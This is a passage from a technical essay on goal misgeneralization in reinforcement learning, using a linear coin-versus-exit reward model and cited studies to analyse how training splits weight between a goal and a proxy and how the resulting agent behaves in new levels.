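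### How long gradient descent takes

Without a penalty, gradient descent eventually reaches (1, 0), but it first fits the ordinary levels. Weights that start at zero soon come close to (0.5, 0.5). The exit-only levels then lower w_p at a rate proportional to e·w_p. Each drop in w_p makes the predicted reward on ordinary levels too low, and gradient descent corrects this by raising both weights equally. This restores half of each drop, so w_p shrinks at a net rate of about e/2.

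The shortfall in the ordinary levels closes at a rate of about 2, because both weights move and both add to the prediction. The exit's weight is removed at a rate of about e/2. These two rates are approximately the eigenvalues of the matrix that governs the updates, which has rows (1 - e, 1 - e) and (1 - e, 1). Gradient descent therefore removes the exit's weight about 4/e times more slowly than it fits the ordinary levels.

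If e = 0.001 and the learning rate is set so that each step halves the shortfall, ten steps reduce the mean squared error from 0.999 to about 0.00025 but leave the weights at about (0.5, 0.5). Halving the exit's weight takes about 5,500 more steps. Stopping early therefore affects both the total weight and how it is split, whereas it affected only the total when coin and exit always occurred together. Separating examples also move weights that start at (0, 1), which would otherwise stay there, but at the same slow rate.

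| Share of exit-only levels, e | w_p/w_g under ridge, L = 0.01 | Time to remove the exit's weight, relative to fitting the common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 7 |

Logistic loss makes the correction even slower. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider an intended feature that always equals the label, 1 or -1, and a proxy that equals the label in a fraction p of examples and its opposite in the rest. Training on separable data converges in direction to the max-margin solution, which here ignores the proxy for any p below 1. But they prove that the proxy's contribution relative to the intended feature's falls only as 1/log t, where t is training time, and falls more slowly the closer p is to 1.

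The simplest case has an exact solution under exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss. With two weights that start at zero and very small steps, the weights at time t satisfy

w_g + w_p = log(1 + 2·p·t) and w_g - w_p = log(1 + 2·(1 - p)·t).

The proxy's weight rises towards half of log(p/(1 - p)) and never falls. Its share shrinks only because the intended feature's weight, w_g, keeps growing. At p = 0.99, the proxy's weight is 43 percent of w_g at t = 1,000, 19 percent at t = 1 million and 9 percent at t = 1 trillion.

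Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the proportion of ordinary examples also matters in neural networks. They started with a dataset in which a spurious feature matched the label in half of the images, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

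Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how much a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature in two-layer networks with an unlimited supply of fresh examples. The core feature determined the label, and the simpler spurious feature agreed with the label in a chosen fraction of examples. The time needed to learn the core feature changed little until the agreement passed a threshold, then rose sharply. Even at 99 percent agreement, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. Separate groups of neurons computed the two features, and those for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned the core one.

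### Shortcuts that max-margin training keeps

With two weights, training converges to the right answer if it continues indefinitely, but it may not when the intended feature is harder to use. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on image data, the max-margin weight vector gets longer as the number of examples grows. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the proxy for most examples and the intended features mainly for the few exceptions.

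They prove that if a proxy takes the values 1 and -1, the max-margin weight on it is at least 1 - 2·√r. Here r is the length of the shortest weight vector on the intended features that handles the exceptions alone, divided by the length of the shortest one that handles all examples. At r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the proxy lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1.

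Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a large feature scale can have a similar effect. In their linear task, the stable feature always equals the label, 1 or -1. The shortcut has a scale of 10 and matches the label in 90 percent of training examples. Another 298 features are random noise. They trained a linear model with logistic loss on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

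After 50,000 passes over the data, the model classified every training example correctly, and its training loss was around 10⁻⁹. Its test accuracy was below 40 percent, worse than guessing. It classified about 90 percent of test examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label, but only about 30 percent when it didn't.

The roughly 100 training exceptions did not correct the model because it fitted them using the noise features. The shortcut has a large scale, so it needs only a small weight to classify the other 900 examples. To fit the exceptions, the model can multiply each one's noise vector by its label, add up the results, and use a multiple of the sum as its weights on the noise features. This moves each exception's score toward its correct label by an amount proportional to the number of features d, but changes the scores of other examples only by random amounts that grow as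 √d.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut's scale is large enough, and there are enough noise features relative to the number of exceptions. The result holds with high probability in large samples, and can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

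To fix this, they change the loss so that it also penalizes scores that are too high, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. They prove that when this task has fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the stable feature. Squared error already does this, since it penalizes predictions above the target as well as below it.

They tried four such losses on deep networks and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this accuracy rose from 70.8 percent with the standard loss to between 75.9 and 80.5 percent. On comments labelled toxic or harmless, it rose from 60.1 percent to between 67.8 and 69.9 percent.

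### Exceptions that a model memorizes

Minimizing squared error does not prevent a model from keeping weight on the proxy if the model has enough spare features to fit each exception separately. Suppose each training level has a spare feature, such as a unique background pattern, that equals q in that level and 0 everywhere else. The spare weights can then cancel any error left by the coin and exit weights, making the fit exact. In an exit-only level, for example, the spare feature can contribute -w_p to cancel the exit's contribution.

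As Muthukumar and colleagues showed, the minimum-norm fit with such features has the same coin and exit weights as a ridge fit, here with λ = q². With m exit-only levels,

w_p / w_g = q² / (q² + m).

With 10,000 levels, ten of them exit-only, and q = 10, the weights are again about (0.52, 0.47). The model predicts the right reward in every training level, including the ten exit-only ones. In a new level with an exit but no coin, the spare features are all zero, so the model predicts 0.47. The training error on the ten exit-only levels would not reveal this problem.

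*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses classification with a noisy core feature, a more precise spurious feature and many noise features. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorize just the exceptions, where that feature is misleading, while a model that uses only the core feature has to memorize the constant fraction of all examples where noise makes the core feature misleading. Memorizing an example takes weight, so the max-margin solution favours the spurious feature when exceptions are rare.

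If at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the correlation, the max-margin classifier can provably have an error of at least two thirds on its worst group. Without the noise features, a model that gives each group equal weight in training can keep this error below a quarter.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare in the training data. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the examples in its worst group, while large networks that fitted the training data perfectly misclassified more than 60 percent. This happened even though the researchers gave examples from rare groups more weight in the loss. Reweighting does not change the max-margin solution, because every example must still have the same minimum margin.

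Discarding examples from the common groups until all groups were the same size worked much better. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4 percent of the data had an error of 15.1 percent on the worst group. Discarding common examples would not help in the coin calculation, because w_p/w_g does not depend on the number of ordinary levels. It helps in the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues because their core feature is noisy, and a model that uses it has less to memorize when there are fewer examples.

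### CoinRun with some coins moved

Langosco and colleagues tested whether separating examples can correct an agent's behaviour in CoinRun, a game where the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles in each level. They trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place, and tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. Their standard set-up used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps.

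Agents trained with only 2 percent of levels randomized missed the coin and went on to the end of a test level much less often than agents trained with none randomized. More randomization reduced this further. Deaths and getting stuck were tracked separately to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents trained without any randomization missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin had some influence on them. In terms of the linear model, their behaviour fits a small weight on the coin better than a weight of zero.

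Training examples help less when they separate the features only slightly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varying the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward, so training does little to correct it.

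### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines separating levels without using weights. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction e of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

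The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. If e is no larger than ε, one such policy pursues the proxy optimally in every level and falls more than β·C short of the best return in deployment. The proof constructs a policy that loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most e. This policy is therefore within the tolerance, but the theorem doesn't show that training will reach it.

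The second theorem concerns regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return there. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is largest, and the policy learns to minimize this maximum. A policy that is optimal in every level has zero regret, so the smallest achievable maximum is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. This assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and the guarantee may be weaker if it cannot.

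In the linear model, an adversary that looks for error would choose exit-only levels, because at weights of (0.5, 0.5) they have a squared error of 0.25 and the ordinary levels have none. If it raised their share from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, removing the exit's weight would take about 7 times as long as fitting the common pattern, instead of 4,000 times.

The experiments used three maze games with a mouse. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Between 0.001 and 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, meaning that they separated the goal from the proxy. The standard method, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, learned the proxy in the corner and chest games unless about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough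 to avoid this. The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The paper compared this with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of these levels. In the corner game, both methods learned the true goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL had exact values for the best possible return, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

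Exact values are rarely available outside simple games, and estimates can mislead the adversary. The paper's practical estimate of the best possible return in a level was the highest return the agent had earned there. In the chest game, agents rarely did well by chance in distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret in those levels was too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than the standard method.

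An adversary that looks only for low returns also fails, because it tends to pick unsolvable levels. In the corner game, for most training distributions, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the levels that such an adversary stored.

Two further results match the linear calculations. In the dish game, when 0.1 percent of the training levels were distinguishing levels, agents trained with the standard method gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained with the standard method for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

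The other result is that the standard method became much less robust when the network received extra copies of the proxy. With the dish's position in a single input channel, the method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The main experiments used six channels for the dish's position and one for the cheese's. In the linear model with L = e = 0.01 and equal scales, going from one copy of the exit feature to six raises the exit's share from 33 to 46 percent.

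### Reaching separating levels and rewarding them correctly

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states two assumptions on which all of these results depend. The first is that training can include levels that separate the proxy from the true goal once the adversary has identified them. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce such levels. When no training levels separated the two, agents trained with ACCEL still learned the true goal if ACCEL's edits could create levels that did, for example by moving the cheese, whereas an adversary that could only replay sampled levels couldn't find any. If nothing available before deployment separates the features, the designer needs methods that don't require separating examples, such as keeping several candidate rewards.

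The second assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This can be hard to ensure, because these levels are rare and people may not have thought about them when they wrote the reward function. In the coin example, suppose a fraction f of the exit-only levels wrongly give a reward of 1. Least squares then gives the exit a weight of f, the average reward in those levels, and gives the coin 1 - f. If exit-only levels make up 0.1 percent of the data and half of them have the wrong reward, the exit gets half the weight even though only one level in 2,000 is wrong. Minimax-regret training does not protect against such errors. If reaching the exit wrongly gives a reward of 1, a policy that ignores the exit has high measured regret in those levels, so the adversary will choose them more often.

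## What the agent does once the features separate

An agent that maximizes reward compares the total reward from each course of action and takes the one with the highest total. If its reward is 60 percent coin and 40 percent exit, it therefore does not usually pursue the coin 60 percent of the time. Depending on the new level, it can go to the coin every time, the exit every time, both or neither.

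The calculations below take the weights as given, regardless of how the fit produced them. Unless stated otherwise, a = b = c = 1, so each weight equals its feature's share. As before, uncited results are short calculations.

### Why the best policy sits at a corner

A policy's value is the weighted sum of its feature expectations,

V = w_g·μ_g + w_p·μ_p,

where μ_g and μ_p are its discounted totals of coins and exits. Each policy can be drawn as a point (μ_g, μ_p) on a chart. Policies of equal value lie on a straight line perpendicular to (w_g, w_p), and a higher value moves the line further in the direction of the weights. The best policies are the last points the line touches before it leaves the set of achievable points.

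The set of feature expectations that policies can achieve is a polygon, or a polytope if there are more than two features. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) describe each policy by the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, these frequencies form a polytope, and every corner comes from a policy that never chooses at random. Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the matching result for the values of several rewards over a fixed number of steps.

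A line that slides across a polygon last touches it at a corner or along a whole edge. If it is an edge, both ends are optimal, so there is always an optimal policy at a corner. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about how often policies visit each state, and adds the converse, that every corner is optimal for some reward.

In the training levels, where coins and exits come in equal amounts, the polygon collapses to a line segment from (0, 0) to some (m, m), and the agent chooses (m, m) under any weights with a positive sum. Moving the coin turns the segment into a polygon with several corners, and the division of weight between the two features then determines which corner the agent chooses.

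Dividing the weight between the two features can lead the agent to compromise, but only if the new level contains a good enough compromise route. Suppose the level has three routes, with feature expectations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and the weights sum to 1. The mixed route then has a reward of 0.45. The rewards of the other two routes equal the two weights, and the larger weight is at least 0.5, so the agent never takes the mixed route, even if the weights are equal. If the mixed route gave (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would be a corner of the convex hull of the feature expectations, and the agent would take it whenever both weights were below 0.55.

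Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, gives a similar example with a logistics terminal and two criteria. The achievable totals have corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The total (1, 2) is also achievable, but it can only tie for best, and only when the first criterion has zero weight. The number of corners can be small even when there are many policies. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) shows a starting position in a 3×3 gridworld with two features where the achievable totals have just five corners, so five policies are enough to cover every pair of weights.

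### Changes of weight that do nothing, and changes that flip the policy

Each corner remains optimal over a range of weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general form of this result, which goes back to Ng and Russell in 2000. A policy is optimal for exactly those weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, each requiring an action the policy takes to be at least as good as an alternative. With two weights, the inequalities mark out a wedge with its tip at the origin. The policy stays optimal as the weights change, until they cross an edge of the wedge and another policy becomes better.

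*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives about the simplest example. An agent on a line earns c·x at position x, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Doubling c doesn't change the agent's direction, but moving c from just above zero to just below zero reverses it.

Xu (2025) proves general versions of both effects in *The Policy Cliff*. If each situation has a single best action, both under the current reward and under all nearby rewards, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. With a finite list of actions, a small enough change in the reward therefore leaves the action in any given situation the same. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a deterministic policy switch from one to the other. Even then, the value that the agent expects changes by at most 1/(1 - γ) times the largest change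 in reward, where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward.

The size of the error in the weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. Larian and colleagues measure the ambiguity left by feedback as the volume of the region of weights that fit that feedback. In a new level, the ambiguity is harmless if even a large region lies entirely inside one wedge, but it can cause harm if a tiny region straddles an edge.

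### When the agent can take only one object

Suppose that the level ends as soon as the agent touches either the coin or the exit. The coin is d_g steps away and the exit d_p steps away. The agent goes to the coin if

w_g·γ^d_g > w_p·γ^d_p,

and to the exit if the inequality is reversed. Taking logarithms, the agent prefers the exit when it is nearer by more than

ln(w_g/w_p) / ln(1/γ) steps.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and γ = 0.99, this distance is 0.405/0.01005, or about 40 steps. The table shows how many steps closer the exit must be for other weights and discount factors.

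| Weights (w_g, w_p) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 4 | 40 | 405 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 10 | 109 | 1,098 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 21 | 219 | 2,196 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 44 | 457 | 4,593 |

A more patient agent, with γ closer to 1, is less likely to choose the exit just because it is nearby. But if the exit has the larger weight, patience works against the designer, because the coin must be nearer than the exit by a margin that grows with γ. With a = 1 and b = 3, gradient descent from zero gives the exit 90 percent of the reward and Adam gives it 75 percent. At γ = 0.99, the coin must be 219 steps nearer than the exit to attract an agent trained on the gradient descent reward, and 109 steps nearer for one trained on the Adam reward.

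Suppose the coin is 100 steps away and the exit is 60. With a weight of 0.60 on the coin and 0.40 on the exit, the coin is worth 0.2196 and the exit 0.2189, so the agent goes to the coin. With weights of 0.59 and 0.41, the values are 0.2160 and 0.2243, so it goes to the exit. Shifting one percentage point of weight to the exit therefore makes the agent miss the coin in every level like this one. Raising the coin's weight from 0.60 to 1 would not change what the agent does in these levels, because it already goes to the coin.

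The switch looks more gradual across many levels. If the difference d_g - d_p is spread evenly between -100 and 100 steps, an agent with weights of (0.6, 0.4) reaches the coin in about 70 percent of levels, and one with (0.75, 0.25) reaches it in all of them. These rates differ from the coin's share of the weight, and the agents do not choose at random.

It is also hard to infer the weights from what an agent does. If a linear reward guided an agent like those in CoinRun, and the coin and exit were equally far away, the agent would go to the exit for any exit weight above 0.5. The coin could still have a weight of 0.49.

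### When the agent can take both

If the level continues after the agent takes one object, and both weights are positive, the agent collects both objects because leaving either behind would give up reward. The designer gets every coin even if the coin's weight is only 0.01, so the agent's behavior in these levels may not reveal a very bad split between the weights.

The weights still affect which target the agent visits first. Suppose a coin and an exit are each 10 steps from the agent in opposite directions, so it reaches the second one at step 30. At γ = 0.99, with weights of 0.6 on the coin and 0.4 on the exit, going to the coin first is worth 0.6·0.904 + 0.4·0.740 = 0.84, and going to the exit first is worth 0.81. With the weights swapped, the agent goes to the exit first. The designer values only coins, so the discounted value to the designer falls from 0.904 to 0.740, a loss of 18 percent.

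When the two weights have opposite signs, the agent seeks the feature with the positive weight and avoids the other. With weights (2, -1), which also fit the training levels, it takes the coin and avoids the exit. With (-0.2, 1.2), which resulted from one of the earlier starting points, it takes the exit and avoids coins.

### A proxy that pays at every step

In training, the agent reaches coin and exit once per level, at the same moment. Suppose that in a new level the coin still pays once and ends the level, but the exit now pays at every step the agent spends on it. Staying there forever is worth

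w_p·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = w_p/(1 - γ).

At γ = 0.99, this is 100·w_p, so the agent prefers the exit if w_p is more than 1 percent of w_g. For example, if the fit gives the coin 98 percent of the reward and the exit 2 percent, the agent never takes the coin.

One might expect the agent to stand on the exit for a while and then fetch the coin. If both are within immediate reach and it waits n steps, the total is

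w_p/(1 - γ) + γⁿ·(w_g - w_p/(1 - γ)).

The delay n appears only in γⁿ. If the bracket is positive, the agent should take the coin at once, which makes γⁿ as large as possible. If the bracket is negative, it should never take the coin. These two policies are corners, and waiting 10 or 1,000 steps gives a point on the edge between them.

Patience is harmful here, whereas it protects the goal when the agent can take only one object and the coin has the larger weight. To be worth as much as the coin, the exit needs 10 percent of the coin's weight at γ = 0.9 but only 0.1 percent at γ = 0.999. Distance from the coin lowers this threshold further. At γ = 0.99, a coin 50 steps away is worth only 61 percent as much as one within immediate reach, so an exit at the agent's feet needs just 0.6 percent of the coin's weight. A time limit raises the threshold. If the level stops after 50 steps, standing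 on the exit is worth 39.5·w_p at γ = 0.99, and the exit needs about 2.5 percent of the weight of a coin within immediate reach.

### When fetching has a cost

Many reward functions also include a known penalty, such as one for energy use or damage. Suppose the fit gives the coin and the exit a weight of 0.5 each, and each trip carries a penalty of 0.6. In training, a trip to both earns 1, for a net gain of 0.4, so the agent goes. Once the two are in different places, a trip to either one earns 0.5, for a net loss of 0.1, so the agent stays where it is.

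The agent would set off again if someone put the coin back beside the exit, so its staying put doesn't show a lack of skill, although an observer might think it does. Discounting alone can't make the agent stay put, because it shrinks a positive reward but never makes it negative. Without a penalty for moving, the agent would always prefer to go somewhere.

If each trip has a cost k between 0.5 and 1, the agent pursues neither object when both weights are below k. At k = 0.6 this happens when the coin's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and at k = 0.9 when it is between 0.1 and 0.9. An even split is therefore the most likely to leave the agent idle. In tasks with high trip costs it may be the least useful choice, though it can look like a safe compromise when the engineer doesn't know which feature is the proxy. If the agent can combine the trips for a total cost below 1, it fetches both objects.

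### When the proxy's values grow

Training fits the weights to the feature values in the training levels. Suppose the exit feature counts doors, and that every training level has one door but a new level has ten in the same place. With weights of 0.9 on the coin and 0.1 on the exit, the ten doors contribute 0.1·10 = 1 and the coin contributes 0.9. If the coin and the doors are equally far away and the agent can take only one of the two, it goes to the doors, although the door accounted for only a tenth of the reward in training.

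If the exit's values grow by a factor of r, an agent equally far from both still chooses the coin only when the coin's share of the weight is above r/(1 + r), which is 91 percent for r = 10. At γ = 0.99, tenfold growth has the same effect as moving the exit ln(10)/ln(1/0.99), or 229, steps closer. With weights of 0.6 on the coin and 0.4 on the exit, the agent used to choose the exit only if it was at least 40 steps nearer than the coin. After tenfold growth, the agent chooses the exit unless it is at least 189 steps farther away.

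Changing the scale of a feature can do harm even when the coin and exit stay together. Under the weights (2, -1), a coin beside ten doors has a predicted reward of 2 - 10 = -8, so the agent would avoid a place that every training level rewarded it for reaching. This can't happen with two positive weights, because increasing either feature raises the predicted reward.

### Softmax policies

A softmax policy does choose at random, giving each option a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the option's value and the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. The rule is also called the Boltzmann policy, among other names. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from control theory and reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

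If the coin is worth 0.6 and the exit 0.4, the probability of choosing the coin is

1 / (1 + exp(-0.2/τ)).

A softmax policy chooses the coin with a probability of 55 percent at temperature τ = 1, 88 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost 100 percent at τ = 0.01. This probability matches the coin's 60 percent share of the weight only at τ ≈ 0.49. Unlike a maximizing policy, a softmax policy also depends on the overall size of the weights. Doubling both weights has the same effect as halving the temperature, so if the weights keep growing during a preference fit, the agent's choices become less and less random.

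Xu proves that this kind of randomness removes the sudden jumps. If no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most δ/(2·τ·(1 - γ)). The guarantee can be weak in practice. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, changing rewards by 0.001 could change a probability by as much as 0.5. The agent also gives up some reward because it sometimes takes actions it values less.

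Language-model training commonly penalizes a policy for moving away from an earlier one, using a measure of difference between probability distributions called the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

log π = log π₀ + R/β + constant,

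where π₀ is the earlier policy, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Each option's old probability is therefore multiplied by exp(R/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the earlier policy chose the coin only 10 percent of the time. With rewards of 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the exit, the new policy chooses it 12 percent of the time at β = 1 and 45 percent at β = 0.1. Even a reward that favours the coin may then leave the agent mostly at the exit, because of where it started.

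*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes an agent towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Under that objective, an agent with weights of (0.6, 0.4) that could reach either object equally easily would take the coin 60 percent of the time, matching the coin's share of the weight.

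Lowering the temperature can first raise and then reduce the agent's chance of picking the coin. Suppose an agent has 100 options: a coin worth 0.4, an exit worth 0.6 and 98 useless actions worth nothing. At a very high temperature, it picks the coin 1 percent of the time. As the temperature falls, the agent picks useless actions less often, and the coin's probability rises to a peak of about 10 percent at τ = 0.114, where the exit's probability is 60 percent. At still lower temperatures, the agent picks the exit more consistently, and the coin's probability falls towards zero.

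Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern, an instance of Goodhart's law, in gridworlds and other small artificial environments. They made proxy rewards by mixing a true reward with a random one in varying proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They explain this using the same polytope. A policy inside it can at first improve on both rewards, but at the boundary it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In a small example with two states and two actions, once the angle between the two rewards passed a critical value, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

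### A slight reward for a means to an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the result can be when all the weight goes to the proxy. Its example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives -1, and the terminal state, which is the real goal, gives a large reward M. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability ε. In the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, from which it always returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

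When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is -1, which the agent gets by moving to the instrumental state and staying there.

Now suppose the reward function gives x in the instrumental state instead of -1 and is otherwise correct. Staying there earns x per step, while the full cycle averages (100 + x)/102. Staying earns more if x is above 100/101, or about 0.99. A reward of 1 percent of M for a step on the way to the goal therefore produces the worst outcome by the true measure. As with the exit that gives a reward at every step, the agent can collect the small reward continually but the large one only rarely.

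Marklund and colleagues are concerned with a particular source of such errors, the confusion of reward with value. The value of a state includes the rewards that it leads to later, so the instrumental state has a high value despite its reward of -1. They say that a reward function conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 - β)·(true reward) + β·(value).

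Their Theorem 1 shows that for any minimum degree of conflation β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximizes the conflated reward has an average true reward of -1. The proof first shows that the agent stays in the instrumental state if that state's learned reward is higher than both the common state's and the average over the rest of the cycle. It then shows that both conditions hold if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β².

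These bounds are stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1 they require M to exceed 900, but a direct calculation for M = 100 and ε = 0.01 shows that the agent switches from perfect behavior to the worst possible once β rises past about 0.02. The theorem means that no fixed degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in all environments of this kind. A small degree can still be harmless in a given environment, as when β = 0.01 with the same M and ε, where the agent takes the best route.

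Marklund and colleagues also show how standard preference learning can cause the confusion. In their model, people judge a short stretch of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the reward is fitted as if people considered only the rewards. If people compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this fitted reward leads to the worst outcome when M exceeds about 1.01.

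This error occurs because the fitting procedure assumes the wrong reason for people's choices, not because features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together as coin and exit do in training. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, each state has its own reward, and the comparisons determine all of these rewards up to a constant that affects no choice. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the wrong reward, whereas an example that separates coin from exit would correct the split between those two features.

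In both problems, the agent responds to a wrong reward in the same way. Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive: the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward, and it can often revisit states with high value but reward well below average. They cite an agent that was trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward and stayed on the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key. They expect the problem in more complex environments too, but their theorem covers only the three-state environment.

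In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a later paper on misspecified rewards more broadly, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe.

### Which conditions lead to which outcome

The table covers an agent that maximizes reward, with a = b = c = 1 in training. It assumes both weights are positive, except in the row for taking both objects at no cost. The row for repeated rewards assumes both objects are within immediate reach, and the row for costs assumes separate trips with negligible discounting. A softmax policy would usually favour the same outcome but sometimes choose another.

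| New situation | Coin only (goal) | Exit only (proxy) | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can take only one | w_g·γ^d_g > w_p·γ^d_p | w_g·γ^d_g < w_p·γ^d_p | Not possible | Never |
| It can take both at no cost | w_p < 0 | w_g < 0 | Both weights positive | Never |
| The coin ends the level, the exit pays at every step | w_p < (1 - γ)·w_g | w_p > (1 - γ)·w_g | Never better than the best single choice | Never |
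| Each trip costs k | w_g > k > w_p | w_p > k > w_g | Both weights above k | Both weights below k |
| It can take only one, at equal distance, and the exit's values are r times as large | w_g > r·w_p | w_g < r·w_p | Not possible | Never |

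## Evidence from trained agents and reward models

If a training method produces agents that reach the coin in 60 percent of new levels and the exit in the rest, three kinds of mixture could explain the result. In a weighted mixture, each agent has fixed weights on both features and goes to whichever object is worth more in that level. In a conditional mixture, each agent pursues only the coin in some situations and only the exit in others. In a mixture across runs, each agent pursues the same object in every level, and 60 percent of training runs produce agents that pursue the coin.

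| Mixture | One agent in many levels | Many agents in one level |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Choice depends on distances, amounts and costs | Agents mostly agree |
| Conditional | Choice changes with some cue, even if distances, amounts and costs stay the same | Agents mostly agree |
| Across runs | Agent nearly always chooses the same object | Agents disagree |

The linear model with weights that start at zero predicts a weighted mixture that is the same in every run.

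Weighted and conditional mixtures can look alike, because "go to the coin if it is near, otherwise to the exit" is a conditional rule that fixed weights with discounting also produce. A small detour can tell them apart. Suppose the exit is 10 steps away, a coin lies one step off the route, and taking it doesn't end the level. At γ = 0.99, an agent with fixed weights picks up the coin if the coin's share is above about 2 percent, since the detour delays the exit by only two steps. An agent that has switched to pursuing only the exit walks past the coin. (This and the other uncited calculations below are worked here.)

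### A yellow line in two colour channels

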